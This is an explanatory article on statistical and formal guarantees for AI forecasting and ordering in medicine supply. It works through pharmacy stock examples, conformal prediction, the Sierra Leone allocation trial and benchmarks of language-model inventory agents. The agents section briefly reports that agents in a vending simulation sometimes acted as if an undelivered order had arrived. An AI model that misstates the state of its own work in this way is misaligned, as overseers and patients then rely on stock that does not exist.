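# Guaranteed Error Bounds and Formal Verification for AI in Medicine Distribution and Hospital Supply

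## Where AI enters medicine supply, and what a guarantee means

Medicine supply moves drugs from factories to patients through wholesalers or national stores, hospital pharmacies and wards. At each step, somebody has to decide how much of each drug to hold, how much to order and where to send it, usually before knowing how many patients will need it. Machine-learning systems now make some of these decisions and advise on others. Developers usually judge such systems by their average error on past data. A mathematical guarantee, by contrast, is a proof that errors will not exceed a certain size or rate, provided certain assumptions are true. Some guarantees come from statistics and others from formal verification, in which a computer usually finds or checks a proof that a system meets a precise requirement.

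### From the central store to the patient

Forecasting is the first step, and it often relies on poor data. According to *Inside Cencora's Approach to AI-Driven Demand Sensing* (Appezzato, 2026), the US drug wholesaler Cencora can see what its customers order but not what patients use. The company recently gave a handful of its buyers an AI tool that compares incoming orders with the forecast and flags products where the forecast needs correcting. The tool also suggests a reason, such as a seasonal rise in demand for flu products or a surge in orders from one customer. It only advises the buyers, who still place the orders.

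Hospitals already use simple software to automate some ordering. Automated dispensing cabinets, the locked, computer-controlled drug cabinets near the wards, count their contents and trigger a reorder when stock falls to a set point, according to the review *Digital Health Revolution in Saudi Arabia*. The consultancy Gartner (2026) expects much more automation and advises healthcare supply chiefs to prepare for supply rooms where computer vision tracks stock, a model predicts demand and the system starts the reorder with minimal human involvement. This is a market forecast, but in such a supply room a wrong prediction could lead to a wrong order before anyone checks it.

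*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system in Sierra Leone that proposes how to divide limited central stock among clinics. Planners can overrule it. Hospitals also have to allocate stock internally, because they can have plenty of a drug but none near the patient who needs it. At Archbold Medical Center in Georgia, a single medicine can be in nearly 100 different places, according to its pharmacy director in Becker's Hospital Review's *The pharmacy strategy that helped avoid 512 drug stockouts*.

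Many vaccines and other biological medicines must stay cold in transit, often between 2 and 8°C. Sensors in the shipment typically report a temperature breach only after it has happened. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, a study that the software company HASH wrote for the UK research funding agency ARIA, proposes a system that predicts from sensor readings, route and weather whether a shipment is heading for a breach, and if so reroutes it or pauses it until the temperature settles. The medicine may spoil if the system misses a breach, and a false alarm delays good stock.

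At the last step, dispensing, AI checks prescriptions and handles packages. A tool at the Singapore hospital group NUHS (2026) automatically flagged one patient's order for metoclopramide and olanzapine. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice in the Middle East* reviews applications including the AI-enabled robots that community pharmacies use for dispensing, packaging and labelling. The typical error in dispensing is a wrong drug rather than a missing one. But dispensing also matters to supply, because its records are used in the next forecast. Those records count what patients received, which is less than what they needed whenever the shelf was empty.

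### Why mistakes are hard to repair

In 2021, a patient at a teaching hospital in southeastern Nigeria needed magnesium sulfate for severe preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The hospital had none, the nearby pharmacies had closed, and the patient died. In *Can AI Help Predict Drug Shortages?*, Okafor (2026) recounts the case as the pharmacist intern on call that night. A full delivery the next morning would have restored the stock, but too late to help the patient.

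*The impacts of medication shortages on patient outcomes* (Phuong, Penm and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 studies, of which 16 reported on deaths. Ten of the 16 found more deaths during shortages, five found no difference and one was mixed. Most of the ten are surveys or interviews in which clinicians and others said what they thought the shortage had caused, so they are better evidence that such deaths happen than of how many there are. The effect of a shortage depends a good deal on the substitute. In one of the five studies that found no difference, leukaemia patients who received idarubicin because daunorubicin had run short did about as well as those who received daunorubicin. By contrast, *Patients perspectives on drug shortages in six European hospital settings* reports that more patients with septic shock died in hospital during a shortage of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood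 pressure, even though doctors had an alternative.

Sometimes no other manufacturer makes the drug that is short. The United States had 227 active drug shortages in the second quarter of 2026, and 48% of the new shortages that year involved products with a single manufacturer, according to AJMC's *Active US Drug Shortages Rise for Third Straight Quarter* (2026). Even a chemically identical product from another country may be unusable, because approvals, labels and packaging rules differ between markets.

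Medicine suppliers have less room than most firms to make up for bad forecasts by holding more stock or reordering quickly. ARIA points out that medicines have strict expiry dates and that many customers insist on a minimum remaining shelf life, such as six months, so a large reserve can go to waste. Lead times, the time between placing an order and receiving it, are often long and rigid. A delay early in production can also make the product miss its later slot in a factory or on a transport route, which delays it further.

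A stock-out occurs when a needed product is unavailable where it is needed, and a national shortage does not always cause one. A hospital with ample stock and several suppliers may be unaffected by a national shortage, while a hospital with heavy use and little stock can run out of a drug with hardly any warning. According to Okafor, the local outcome depends on consumption, stock on hand, supplier lead times, how concentrated the purchasing is, and whether clinically suitable alternatives exist. A guarantee meant to protect patients therefore has to apply to the stock at a particular location.

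### One pharmacy and its weekly order

Suppose a hospital pharmacy stocks one life-saving injectable. Demand averages 40 vials a week with a standard deviation of 10, so the wards use between 30 and 50 in a typical week. Every Sunday night the pharmacist counts the vials and places an order, and the wholesaler delivers before Monday's first dose, a lead time of one night. Unused vials carry over to the next week.

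The pharmacist's rule is to order enough to bring the stock back to a fixed number, called the order-up-to level. If the level is 64 and 22 vials remain, the order is 42. With overnight delivery, the pharmacy then starts every week with 64 vials and has a stock-out only if that week's demand is higher than 64.

This rule is a policy, which is any rule that maps the current state of the stock to an order. A neural network can also be a policy, and might take in the stock count, recent demand and the season, and return the number of vials to order. The pharmacist's rule fits in one sentence, and anyone can see what it will do next week. But a network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what it will order in a week unlike those it was trained on.

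Proving anything about a policy requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always, or almost always, do. "Keep enough stock" is too vague to prove, but "in each week, the probability of a stock-out is at most 1%" is precise enough. This bound applies to each week separately, so the risk over a year can be much higher. If the weekly probability is exactly 1% and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one stock-out in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. A hospital that wants a guarantee for the whole year has to specify a limit on the yearly probability.

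The specification also needs a second clause that caps the stock at what the wards can use before it expires, because otherwise an order for 10,000 vials would easily meet the 1% limit. Within those limits, the policy is free to save money. An essay from the research lab Ink & Switch makes the same distinction between goals and hard limits for a delayed vaccine shipment. The controller should keep waste, delay, cost and stock-out risk low, but it must never deliver a batch that has failed or still awaits a quality assessment, and must never divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one.

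### Three kinds of guarantee

Every guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this bound holds". The kinds differ mainly in what comes after the "if".

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated range and involves no probabilities. For the pharmacy, this means that if weekly demand never exceeds 70 vials and every delivery arrives in full and on time, an order-up-to level of 70 never leads to a stock-out. The proof takes one line for the pharmacist's rule. It is harder for a neural network, because it has to show that the network's order brings the stock up to at least 70 for every stock count from 0 to 70 and every recent demand history in the allowed range. Eight past weeks with demand anywhere from 0 to 70 give about 650 trillion histories, too many to test one by one, so the proof has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once.

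A model-based probabilistic guarantee holds with a computed probability if the world model is right. The world model is a mathematical description of the supply system, including how demand varies, how long deliveries take and what can go wrong. If the pharmacy's weekly demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, and deliveries arrive in full and on time, then an order-up-to level of 64 keeps the probability of a stock-out in any week below 1%. This is because 64 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution has about 0.8% of its probability beyond that point. Operations researchers call the probability of meeting a period's demand from stock the service level, which here is just over 99%.

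A small change to the world model can change the answer a lot. Suppose delivery took two weeks instead of one night. The level, which now counts vials on order as well as vials on the shelf, would have to cover three weeks of demand, two for delivery and one until the next order. Demand over three independent weeks averages 120 vials with a standard deviation of about 17 (10 times the square root of 3), so the level for the same 1% limit rises from 64 to 161.

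The bell curve is also an assumption, and the pharmacist may not trust it. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, needs only the mean and the standard deviation. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability that demand lies *k* or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + *k*²). Getting that bound down to 1% requires a *k* of about 10, which puts the order-up-to level at about 140 with overnight delivery. Dropping the bell-curve assumption therefore adds about 76 vials, nearly two weeks of average demand, and these get closer to their expiry date while in stock.

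According to Ink & Switch, a model-based guarantee covers the behaviours that the world model represents, including unlikely ones. This is its main advantage over testing on past data, where the worst combinations of events may never have occurred. The guarantee is also limited to what the model represents, so if nobody included a port closure, the proof does not cover one.

A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability if new cases resemble the calibration cases, which are past cases that the developers keep out of training and use to measure prediction errors. The data need not follow a bell curve. Suppose the pharmacist has 99 calibration weeks and sets the order-up-to level at the fifth-highest demand among them, say 58 vials. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the 99 old weeks and the coming week would not change their joint probability. The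 coming week is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. Its demand can exceed the old fifth-highest only if it ranks among the top five, so the probability of a stock-out is at most 5%, again if the delivery arrives. The 5% applies to the whole procedure of collecting 99 weeks and then facing one more, not to the specific level of 58 vials, which would be too low if the 99 weeks had been unusually quiet.

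A guarantee's assumptions most often fail because of distribution shift, a change in the process that generates the data after the developers have trained or calibrated the model. Shortages can cause this shift. In *Why 5 Injectable Drugs Have Been in Shortage* (McGovern, 2026), Marissa Reigelman of the standards body US Pharmacopeia explains that when clinicians run out of one drug and switch to another, demand for the second rises and may push it into shortage too. If this happens to the pharmacy's injectable, average demand might rise from 40 to 55 vials a week with the same bell-shaped spread. The level of 64, with its 1% limit, would then fail in about 18% of weeks, and the level of 58, with its 5% limit, in about 38%. Demand would exceed the supposed maximum of 70 in about 7% of weeks. All three proofs would still be correct, but they assume average demand of 40 vials a week.

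All three examples assume that the wholesaler delivers the vials, but a proof about the order cannot guarantee that the factory will make them. With average demand back at 40 a week, a full stock of 64 lasts about eleven days after deliveries stop, and a stock of 140 lasts three and a half weeks. Some shortages last far longer than any hospital's stock could. McGovern describes five injectables, including the painkiller fentanyl and the local anaesthetic lidocaine, whose shortages have all lasted over a decade. Each of the five depends on at least one starting material that comes from a single country.

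## Why high average accuracy does not show safety

The pharmacy's specification limits the probability of a stock-out in each week at one location, and a system can break that limit even if its average error is very low. A low average error is still useful, because better forecasts let a pharmacy hold less stock at the same risk.

### Missing vials and spare vials

Developers often train forecasting models to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. If weekly demand varies at random around an average of 40 vials, the forecast with the lowest mean squared error is 40 every week. But a pharmacist who followed that forecast and restocked to 40 vials each week would run out in about half of all weeks.

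This happens because squared error counts a vial too many and a vial too few as equally bad. In a pharmacy, a spare vial ties up some money and may expire, while a missing one may lead to a death. Operations researchers handle this kind of imbalance with the newsvendor formula, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy copies before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose a missing vial is 99 times as bad as a spare one, and count the harm from a spare vial as 1. If the wards will need one more vial with probability *P*, stocking it prevents an average harm of 99 × *P* and adds an average harm of 1 − *P*. It is worth stocking if *P* is more than 1%. The best stock level therefore covers demand in 99/(99 + 1), or 99%, of weeks. On the bell curve that is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or about 63 vials, just under the pharmacist's level of 64.

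The ratio of 99 is a value judgement that no forecast can supply. A ratio of 9 would put the level at 53 vials, and a ratio of 999 would put it at 71. All these levels depend on the upper tail of demand, the rare weeks with many patients, whereas the average error mostly reflects ordinary weeks.

Suppose the pharmacist can choose between two forecasting systems and always stocks 24 vials more than the forecast. The first system is wrong by 8 vials every week. The second is wrong by only 4 vials in 19 weeks out of 20, but in the twentieth its forecast is 40 vials too low. Its average error is 5.8 vials, so it is more accurate on average than the first. But it would leave the pharmacy 16 vials short every twentieth week, while the first system would never cause a stock-out.

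*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in dividing scarce stock among clinics. Some clinics already have plenty, so a better forecast for them changes nothing. A model trained for accuracy gives them the same weight as clinics about to run out. If the model is too simple to fit both groups, it can be wrong about both, however much data it has. The researchers retrained their model with more weight on the clinics where the forecast affected the allocation. In a test on one month of records from Sierra Leone, this cut average unmet demand from 18% to 13% at ten facilities with large allocations, and from 17% to 11% at ten with small ones.

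### Twenty wrong orders a week

A large hospital pharmacy might stock 2,000 product lines. A system that makes one decision per line each week and gets 99% of them right makes 20 errors a week, or 1,040 a year. Its accuracy is the same whether the errors fall at random, so that each line goes wrong about once every two years, or fall on the same 20 lines every week. The second pattern is a real worry because the system has few past records to learn from for drugs that the hospital rarely uses, such as antidotes.

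The choice of unit also matters. In Chung and colleagues' data from Sierra Leone, the average facility used 562 tablets of 500 mg paracetamol a month and 20 ampoules of oxytocin, which treats bleeding after childbirth. On a score that adds up units, a 4% rise in paracetamol would outweigh the loss of all the oxytocin. Chung and colleagues avoided this by dividing each product's consumption by its standard deviation before averaging. This stops common products from dominating the score, but a gain in one product can still offset a loss in another.

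### One error in fifty hospitals

Average accuracy does not show whether hospitals run short at the same time. Suppose 50 hospitals each run out of an injectable drug in 1% of weeks. If these stock-outs are independent, five or more hospitals run out in the same week only about once in 130 years, and a hospital that is short can nearly always borrow from a neighbour. Now suppose all 50 use the same forecasting model, and in 1% of weeks it underestimates demand everywhere and they all run out. The average is unchanged, but about once every two years no hospital has any stock to lend.

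Supply shocks also hit many places at once. Chung and colleagues report that Sierra Leone's government made no national allocation of its free medicines in the last quarter of 2023, because donors had provided too little. Their system had gone nationwide only a quarter earlier, and although it could divide stock well, it could not make up for the shortage. Penn Today lists an attempted coup, a disease outbreak and a widespread power cut among other disruptions to the country's medicine supply. Heavy rain and poor roads can also delay deliveries, according to Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* (2026). A test on past data covers such events only if they happened during the test period.

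One possible remedy for shared errors is to have several different models vote on each order. If three models are each wrong in 1% of weeks and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong in the same week 0.03% of the time, or about once in 65 years. If they are always wrong in the same weeks, the vote fails in 1% of weeks, as often as a single model would.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe this experiment in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They point out that electrical isolation and separate power supplies make independence plausible for hardware faults, but that programming errors come from human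 reasoning. Forecasting models that learn from the same records have at least as much in common as the 27 versions did.

### Demand that nobody recorded

Developers measure accuracy against dispensing records, which leave out patients the pharmacy turned away. Statisticians call this omission demand censoring, and it can make a failing system look accurate.

Suppose the pharmacy starts with an order-up-to level of 40, and patients who find the shelf empty go elsewhere. The pharmacy can record at most 40 vials in any week, so the recorded average is 36 even though true demand averages 40. If a system uses the recorded average as its estimate of demand and sets the level to match, the level drops to 36. The recorded average then falls to 34, and the system lowers the level to 34. At that level, the pharmacy runs out in 73% of weeks.

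Meanwhile, the measured accuracy has improved. Even the best forecast is wrong by 8 vials on average when compared with true demand. But a forecast of 32 is wrong by only about 2.5 vials when compared with the records from a pharmacy with a level of 34, because most weeks now have the same entry.

Chung and colleagues dealt with censoring by dropping every observation with a stock-out from the training data, so that consumption equals demand in the rest. But stock-outs tend to happen when demand is high, so this removes many of the busiest periods. For the pharmacy with a level of 40, the weeks without a stock-out average 32 vials, which is even further from the true figure than 36. The bias is small at well-stocked sites, where few weeks are dropped, and large where shortages are common.

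The researchers recognise that the remaining data can differ systematically from what they removed. To compensate, they also trained the model on estimates of need based on the number of women and children living near each facility, which they calculated from census data, satellite images and travel times. These estimates are rough and miss seasonal changes, but a stock-out at a clinic does not lower its estimate. The researchers cannot fully measure how well the correction works using past records, because the refused patients are missing from the test data too.

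### How much testing can establish

A tester with reliable records could count stock-outs instead of averaging forecast errors. Suppose the tester observes 3,000 independent weekly orders and no stock-outs. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, but collecting 3,000 weekly orders from one pharmacy would take about 58 years.

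The pharmacy's limit of 1% is easier to test, but showing that the model meets it still takes 299 weeks without a stock-out, or nearly six years. The developers could not retrain the model during that time, because a retrained model is a new system with no record of its own, whereas the Sierra Leone system retrains every quarter.

Pooling data from many hospitals adds little evidence of safety if the main danger is a shock or a model error that affects all of them at once. Fifty hospitals produce 3,000 weekly orders in 60 weeks, but in that case the tester has only 60 independent trials, which bound the failure rate at about 5% rather than 0.1%.

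A record without stock-outs is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. If every weekly stock-out probability from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, after 300 weeks without a stock-out the probability of having none in the next 300 is only about 50%.

Butler and Finelli made this kind of calculation for life-critical software such as flight controls, where the requirement can be a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. For one program, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software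 Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is fairly modest.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough even for the one-in-a-billion target. A weekly ordering system fits this description. At a tenth of a second per order, a computer could work through 3,000 orders in five minutes.

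Fast testing uses simulated demand and deliveries, so it can show that software is reliable in the simulation but not that the simulation resembles the hospital. For example, if the simulator draws every week's demand from a bell curve centered on 40 vials, a million simulated weeks without a stock-out don't show what happens when average demand rises to 55.

### The Sierra Leone trial

Average results can still be valuable, as the Sierra Leone trial shows. Every quarter, the country's National Medical Supplies Agency distributes free medicines, most of them donated, for pregnant women and children under five. Before the trial, staff divided the stock with a spreadsheet that predicted demand from the average of the previous three months, and officials estimated that about 42% of facilities' requests went unfilled. Uneven distribution was part of the problem, since some clinics ran out while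 others had surpluses that often expired.

Chung and colleagues forecast demand with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For the trial, they had at most 37 monthly records for any product at any facility, too few to learn from separately. They therefore trained the model on all facilities together, so that patterns such as the malaria season could carry over from clinics with good records to clinics with poor ones. A linear programme, a standard method for finding the best solution within linear constraints, then divides the available stock to minimise average unmet demand across many possible levels of demand.

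The researchers train the random forest twice. They first train it for accuracy and calculate the allocation that would result. They then retrain it with extra weight on the facilities that this allocation would probably leave short. In a test on historical data, the extra weighting reduced unmet demand by 5% compared with the same system trained only for accuracy.

In the same test, a simpler method that divided the stock by population and ignored recent consumption left about a sixth as much demand unmet as allocating by the three-month average. The full system left 98% less demand unmet than the old spreadsheet, although this figure is based on recorded consumption rather than actual demand.

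In mid-2023 the government used the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random, and the usual method in the other 11. Local planners mostly followed the proposed allocations, with an overlap of 89% to 100% depending on the district. Since nobody could observe unmet demand, the researchers measured consumption. Total demand is consumption plus unmet demand, so if the allocation does not affect demand, each extra unit consumed reduces unmet demand by one unit. This would not hold if well-stocked clinics handed out medicines that patients did not need. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, and consumption still rose by 16% after a deliberately pessimistic allowance for it.

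The main analysis compared 312 facilities in the five districts with 746 elsewhere, weighted so that their earlier trend matched that of the 312. Consumption of the allocated products was 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. The published coefficient and standard error imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 34%, and alternative analyses gave increases of 13% to 30%. There is therefore good evidence that the effect was positive, but its size is uncertain.

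The benefit was also uneven. Consumption rose by 36% at hospitals and larger health centres, but at small health posts the estimated rise of 10% was not statistically significant. At facilities that had run out of something before the trial, consumption rose by 32%. In *Behind the Paper*, one of the researchers recalls wondering whether to prioritize rural clinics or larger facilities. Field visits showed that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, which forced patients to travel to the larger facilities.

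Stock-outs fell by 4.6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers chose not to target stock-outs because giving nothing to a few busy facilities and plenty to everyone else can minimise their number. Suppose there are 150 doses for one hospital that needs 100 and ten clinics that each need between 5 and 15, with an average of 10. Giving every clinic 15 doses causes only one stock-out, at the hospital, but 100 patients go without while about 50 doses are left over. Giving the hospital 100 doses and each clinic 5 can cause ten stock-outs, but only about 50 patients go without.

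The researchers' choice makes sense when there is too little medicine for everyone. It also means the system protects the national total but not any particular clinic. A clinic can receive nothing if its forecast is too low, or if the same doses would probably meet more demand elsewhere. The trial showed a large average benefit but did not establish a worst-case bound. It covered one round of allocation, so it could not have measured the rate of a failure that happens once in ten years.

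### Agents that manage stock on their own

Planners in Sierra Leone review each proposal before any supplies move. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by using software tools, could place orders for months without review. So far, much of the evidence about such agents comes from simulated businesses with no patients. The Decoder reported that in the original Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a vending machine, agents sometimes acted as if an order had arrived when it had not, and then got stuck or gave up. Andon Labs, which developed the benchmark, said it would consider the benchmark solved when models earned a lot with very little variation between runs. The headline score in the successor is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so a high score does not by itself show that the variation is small.

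*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four language models on managing an importer's stock. Each model ran 50 scenarios, each lasting 26 simulated weeks, and could infer hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier only from noisy signs. The skill score is 0 for an order-up-to rule that ignores these signs, and 1 for a statistical program that sees the same information as the model but also knows the simulator's true probabilities.

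The overall scores of the four models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of them did worse overall than the simple rule. These two still beat the rule in about half of their scenarios and did worse in the rest, so a single good run would have been poor evidence about the next one.

All four models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But in the scenarios with long port congestion and rising demand, 34–43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified a problem still ended in a stock-out. Deb and Krishnan caution that this is partly because the most obvious problems were also the most severe.

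The two lowest-scoring models had the fewest stock-outs in the weeks when they had identified a problem. They seem to have lost money by overspending on protection against stock-outs. In this simulation, a missing unit costs $20 and a unit shipped by sea costs $4, so overspending soon outweighs the benefit. The ranking might be quite different with a hospital's costs.

In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), four of five newer agents also did worse than a rule-based inventory system. The five agents, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each ran 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. As in a real pharmacy, they could see sales but not unmet demand.

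A small change in the task can greatly lower a model's average score. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested a language model on steady demand with different lead times. In one setting, increasing the lead time from zero to four periods lowered the model's average score from 0.619 to 0.015, while the score of a conventional operations-research method fell from 0.778 to 0.519. In another setting, the same change lowered the model's score only from 0.966 to 0.842. A hospital that tested such an agent only with overnight delivery would therefore not know how it would perform if deliveries slowed.

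### Should patients wait for a guarantee?

The manual process has no guaranteed error bound either. If an AI system does better on average, withholding it until someone proves a bound would harm the patients it could have helped in the meantime.

This argument is convincing in Sierra Leone, where the available figures support the government's decision not to wait. The system costs $30 a month to run, and Chung and colleagues estimate the cost at $5.24 per healthy year of life gained, which implies a gain of about 69 healthy years annually. The researchers consider their estimate of the health benefit conservative, because for each medicine they assumed the smallest benefit among the conditions it treats. On their assumptions, a year's delay would have lost at least that many healthy years. If the system had a 1% chance each year of a serious nationwide failure, that failure would have to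 cause the loss of more than 6,900 healthy years to cancel the gain. A loss that large seems unlikely, because planners can overrule the system's proposals and the next allocation is normally only three months away.

Suppose instead that a well-run group's 50 hospitals already meet demand in 99% of weeks, and that fully automatic ordering would mainly save money on stock. Patients would gain little from getting automatic ordering a year earlier, but a shared failure could leave all 50 hospitals without the injectable in the same week. The group also cannot learn the probability of such a failure from experience. After three years without one, the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability is still 63%.

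The group can get much of the benefit of better forecasts straight away, without full automation, by having the system recommend orders for pharmacists to approve. The case for a guarantee becomes strong when the group wants to remove that approval, particularly for drugs with no good substitute.

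## Bounding the error of a forecast with conformal prediction

In the earlier example of a statistical guarantee, the pharmacist set the order-up-to level at the fifth-highest demand among 99 past weeks. That level would be the same in a busy flu season and a quiet summer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, ranks a forecasting model's past errors instead of past demand. The ranking gives a safety margin to add to each new forecast, with a bound on how often demand will exceed the total. The proof of this bound doesn't depend on how the model works, so the model can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

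### From past errors to a safety margin

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general algorithm. For a pharmacy it has four steps:

1. Train the forecasting model on older weeks, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run the model on *n* other weeks, the calibration set, and record each error as actual demand minus forecast.
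3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in place *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the acceptable probability of a miss, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add that error to each new forecast.

The result is an upper limit on demand, used as the order-up-to level. It has no lower limit because only demand above the forecast can cause a stock-out. When errors in both directions matter, such as for a delivery date, the forecaster ignores the sign of the errors and gets a range on both sides of the forecast.

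Suppose the pharmacist has 199 calibration weeks and wants 99% coverage, so α is 0.01. Since 200 × 0.99 = 198, the margin is the 198th smallest error, which is the second largest. If that error is 23 vials and the model forecasts 46 vials for a week in flu season, the order-up-to level is 69. For a summer week with a forecast of 35, the level is 58.

The bound follows from ranking the coming week's error among the 199 calibration errors, from smallest to largest. If the 200 errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Demand exceeds the level only if the new error is larger than the 198th smallest calibration error, which puts it in place 199 or 200. The probability of that is 2/200, or 1%. In general, a miss happens only if the new error lands in the top *n* + 1 − *k* of *n* + 1 places. Because *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 −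 α), the probability of a miss is at most α. Ties can only lower this probability.

The calibration weeks have to be separate from the training weeks. A model usually fits the weeks it was trained on better than new ones, so using its errors on those weeks would make the margin too small. A bad model does not invalidate the guarantee, but its large errors make the margin large, so the pharmacy has to hold more spare stock.

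### How much data a small risk needs

With 199 calibration weeks and a 99.9% target, the formula gives place ⌈200 × 0.999⌉ = 200, but there are only 199 errors, so the method sets the margin to infinity. A finite margin requires (*n* + 1) × 0.999 to be no more than *n*, so *n* must be at least 999. One pharmacy would need about 19 years to collect 999 weeks of data.

Rarely used drugs are a particular problem. Suppose patients need a certain antidote in one week out of 200. The calibration set of 199 weeks may then contain a single week of use, and the 198th smallest error is zero. With a forecast of about zero, the method would recommend stocking no antidote. Its 99% guarantee would still be correct, because nobody needs the drug in 99.5% of weeks. A useful target would have to be much stricter, perhaps 99.99%, which would require 9,999 weeks of data, or 192 years. For such drugs, a clinical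 rule, like always keeping enough to treat one patient, is a better basis for the stock level than the hospital's records.

Even with enough data, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the pharmacist might have collected, as in the earlier example with 99 weeks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the weeks are independent and follow the same distribution, the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a Beta distribution. With 199 weeks and a 99% target, the coverage has a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The pharmacist's margin has a 41% chance of leaving a weekly stock-out probability above 1%, and a 9% chance of leaving one above 2%.

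A pharmacist who wants more confidence can choose a larger margin. Using the largest of 299 calibration errors as the margin gives 95% confidence that the weekly probability of a larger error is at most 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for the tester who needed 299 weeks without a stock-out to confirm that limit.

### What 99% can hide

The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. Suppose a planner calibrates one margin for a district's 25 clinics, as a percentage of each clinic's forecast. The smallest clinic has very few patients, so its demand varies much more in percentage terms than demand at the others. If it has enough stock in only 80% of weeks while the other 24 have enough in 99.8%, the overall figure is still 99%. The district then has about 13 stock-outs a year, ten of them at the smallest clinic.

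*From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in forecasts of battery health. The target was 90%, and coverage across all measurements was 90.6%. But coverage was 78.7% in the worst batch and 64.2% for the worst battery cell, and more than a quarter of the cells were below 85%.

The planner can fix the problem by calibrating each clinic separately. The small clinic's margin then depends only on its own past errors, and the ranking proof applies within that clinic. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works for any grouping the planner chooses without looking at the calibration data, whether by clinic, drug, season or size of forecast.

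Separate guarantees require more data, because each group needs at least 1/α − 1 cases of its own, or 99 for a 99% target. Each of the 25 clinics can collect 99 weeks of data in about two years. If the planner also wants a guarantee for each season, each clinic gets only 13 weeks of data per season each year, so collecting 99 takes nearly eight years. Putting all the small clinics into one group would be quicker, but the guarantee would again be an average, this time over small clinics.

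A guarantee for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose the model uses the outdoor temperature, measured so finely that no exact value ever recurs. Demand might be about 40 vials at every temperature except one, where it is 400. However many weeks of data the pharmacist had, almost certainly none would be at exactly that temperature, so the data would not show the spike. A method that guarantees 99% coverage at every temperature, whatever the true pattern of demand, must therefore allow for a spike of any height at any temperature. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such a method must return an infinitely long range at least 99% of the time.

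This result applies to every forecasting method, not only conformal prediction. A planner can avoid it by assuming more about demand, for example that demand changes gradually with temperature, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption too.

### Trends, outbreaks and new patients

Exchangeability has to hold for the errors, not for demand. Demand can grow with the town as long as the model predicts the growth correctly. But if demand grows by 5 vials a year and the pharmacy updates neither the model nor the margin, after two years the forecasts are 10 vials too low on average. If the errors keep the same bell-shaped spread, a margin of 23 vials is then too small in about 10% of weeks instead of 1%.

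Outbreaks are harder to deal with because weeks of high demand come one after another, so once an outbreak has started, the coming week no longer resembles a random draw from the calibration set. Suppose outbreaks make up 1% of weeks in the long run. A margin that is large enough in every ordinary week but too small in every outbreak week still has 99% coverage, so the guarantee permits a stock-out in every week of every outbreak.

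Censored demand causes a different failure: the calibration errors are too small, and the bound applies to vials dispensed rather than vials needed.

Coverage can fall sharply when new cases differ from the cases used for calibration. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports tests of five models for chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four of the five met the target on patients from the calibration dataset. On patients from a different hospital database, coverage was only 21–25% for all five. A hospital group that buys a forecasting system calibrated elsewhere runs a similar risk.

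A planner who knows how the mix of orders has changed can reweight the calibration errors to match. If rural clinics now account for twice their former share of orders, for example, their errors can count for more in the ranking. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this works only if the planner knows the change in the mix, or can estimate it very accurately, and if demand at a clinic with given characteristics behaves as it did before. The second condition does not hold during an outbreak.

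### A margin that adjusts itself

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for data that change in unknown ways. The method widens the predicted range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that adjusts the margin directly:

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + η(*e*ₜ − α)

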